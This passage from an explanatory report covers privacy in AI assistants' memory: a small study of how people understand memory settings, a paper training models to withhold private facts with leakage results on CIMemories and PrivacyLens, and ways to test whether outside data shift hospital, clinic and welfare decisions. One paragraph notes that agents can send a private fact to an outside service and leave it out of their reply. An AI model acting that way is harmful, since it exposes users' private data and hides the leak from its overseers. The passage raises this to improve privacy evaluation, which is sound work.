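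People also have to understand the settings. Tonni (2026), in *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You*, asked 20 people to choose how far an assistant could reuse the fact that somebody had bought a desk for a temporary workspace. They could allow no use in recommendations, use for the same task only, or use for any task. They then saw one example of what their rule allowed and one of what it blocked, and predicted whether it would allow two more cases. Ten got at least one wrong or were unsure. The exact proportion means little, because the participants were friends and classmates of the researchers and half of them finished in 41 seconds or less. Regardless of the sample, the preview was flawed because every available rule would have blocked its blocked example, which therefore gave people no information about the rule they had chosen.

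#### Training assistants to withhold facts

Training can change what a model does with the memories it receives. *It Takes Two*, published in May 2026, starts with invented tasks, each with lists of facts to include and facts to leave out. The model writes an explanation for each choice. Two copies of the model then act as teachers, one given the reasons for including facts and the other given the reasons for withholding them. Training adjusts the model so that its answers are likely under both teachers, which favours answers that complete the task without disclosing too much.

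The improvement on CIMemories, from about 26% of sensitive facts leaked to under 5% after 48 tasks, was for a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. An older training method that gave each answer a single score reduced leakage only to about 21%. Results on the paper's main test varied between models, as these examples of small models show.

| Model and number of parameters | Included the needed facts | Withheld the private facts | Did both |
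|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Instruct, 4 billion | 66% → 64% | 58% → 85% | 36% → 55% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning, 4 billion | 75% → 69% | 33% → 82% | 26% → 57% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 68% → 62% | 35% → 84% | 23% → 53% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 53% → 81% | 65% → 82% | 35% → 66% |

The three Qwen models became slightly less useful, while Llama became much more useful. All of them improved at doing both things at once, but still failed in a third to nearly half of cases. On PrivacyLens, which tests agents that use tools, leakage by the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 Instruct fell only from 57% to 47%. The training therefore carried over to different tasks, but much less strongly than one would expect from the CIMemories result alone.

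The CIMemories comparison counts leaks but does not show how many necessary facts the trained model kept in its messages. The paper also evaluated only final answers, so it would have missed any leaks in a model's reasoning or tool use. That matters for agents, which can send a private fact to an outside service and then leave it out of their reply.

The researchers also tried an apparently simpler method, training the model to respond as if the forbidden facts were absent, but it did worse. The model became better at withholding private facts but much worse at including the facts it needed. The researchers argue that removing the forbidden facts doesn't teach a model what to do with the others. Even if comparing responses with and without certain data is a good way to examine a model, it can therefore be a poor way to train one.

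### Comparing decisions with and without outside data

A model can pass all of these checks and still select the wrong people, because even correctly labelled and approved data can shift its choices. To check those choices against the stated goal, the hospital would train two versions of its cost model, identical except for the outside data, and score the same patients with both. It would then measure the patients' need independently of cost, for instance by having doctors examine them without knowing their scores.

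The doctors would need to examine only a sample of patients. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 patients and places for 1,000. In the worked example, about 370 patients would be on both lists, so their need cannot affect the comparison. Using the access data would replace the other 630 or so with different patients, and these swaps would account for the whole fall in the list's average need, from 2.5 units above the mean to 1.4. The patients who lost their places would therefore average about 1.7 units more need than those who gained them. If doctors examined 50 patients from each group, the random error in the comparison would be at most about 0.4 units, so the difference would be easy to detect.

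The clinic's test would be slower, because no examination can show whether a patient would respond to a phone call. Staff would have to call a random half of the patients on each list and compare attendance between the two halves. To distinguish a rate of 19 saved visits per 100 calls from a rate of 10, they would need roughly 1,000 patients in each of the four groups. The clinic might reasonably decide to run the test before signing a long contract for credit data.

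For the comparison to be valid, the hospital has to retrain the version without access data, because blanking out a column in the existing model would leave its other weights unchanged. The measure of need must also be free of the label's flaw. Existing medical records would be a poor choice, because they undercount illness in people with bad access to care.

If the outside data improve predictions of cost but the new patients need less care, the second and third parts of the test for objective creep are met. If predictions improve and the new patients need more care, the data served the goal. The fourth part still requires documents or interviews, because comparing lists cannot show what anyone decided.

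Several teams have carried out part of this comparison.

| Study | Compared results with and without some of the data | Measured an outcome other than the label |
|---|---|---|
| Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, on arrests | Yes, the location of the arrest | Simulated only |
| Berg and colleagues, on online credit | Yes, the digital footprint | Partly, through later credit bureau scores |
| Obermeyer and colleagues, on health costs | No, they changed the label instead | Yes, illnesses and test results |
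| Vaithianathan and colleagues, on child welfare | No | Yes, hospital treatment for injuries |
| *It Takes Two*, on assistants | Yes, facts the assistant should ignore | No |

Among studies that used real data, the study of the German furniture shop came closest to such a test, and its result was favourable. Customers' digital footprint helped to predict defaults and also later changes in bureau scores, which the shop did not control. The two outcomes may overlap, because an unpaid bill can lower a bureau score.

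Allegheny County could probably run a further test with existing records. It could retrain its screening tool without the jail and addiction treatment records, score the same past referrals with both versions, and see which better identifies children whom hospitals later treated for injuries. Investigations may have prevented some injuries, so the county would have to compare children who received the same response to the original call.
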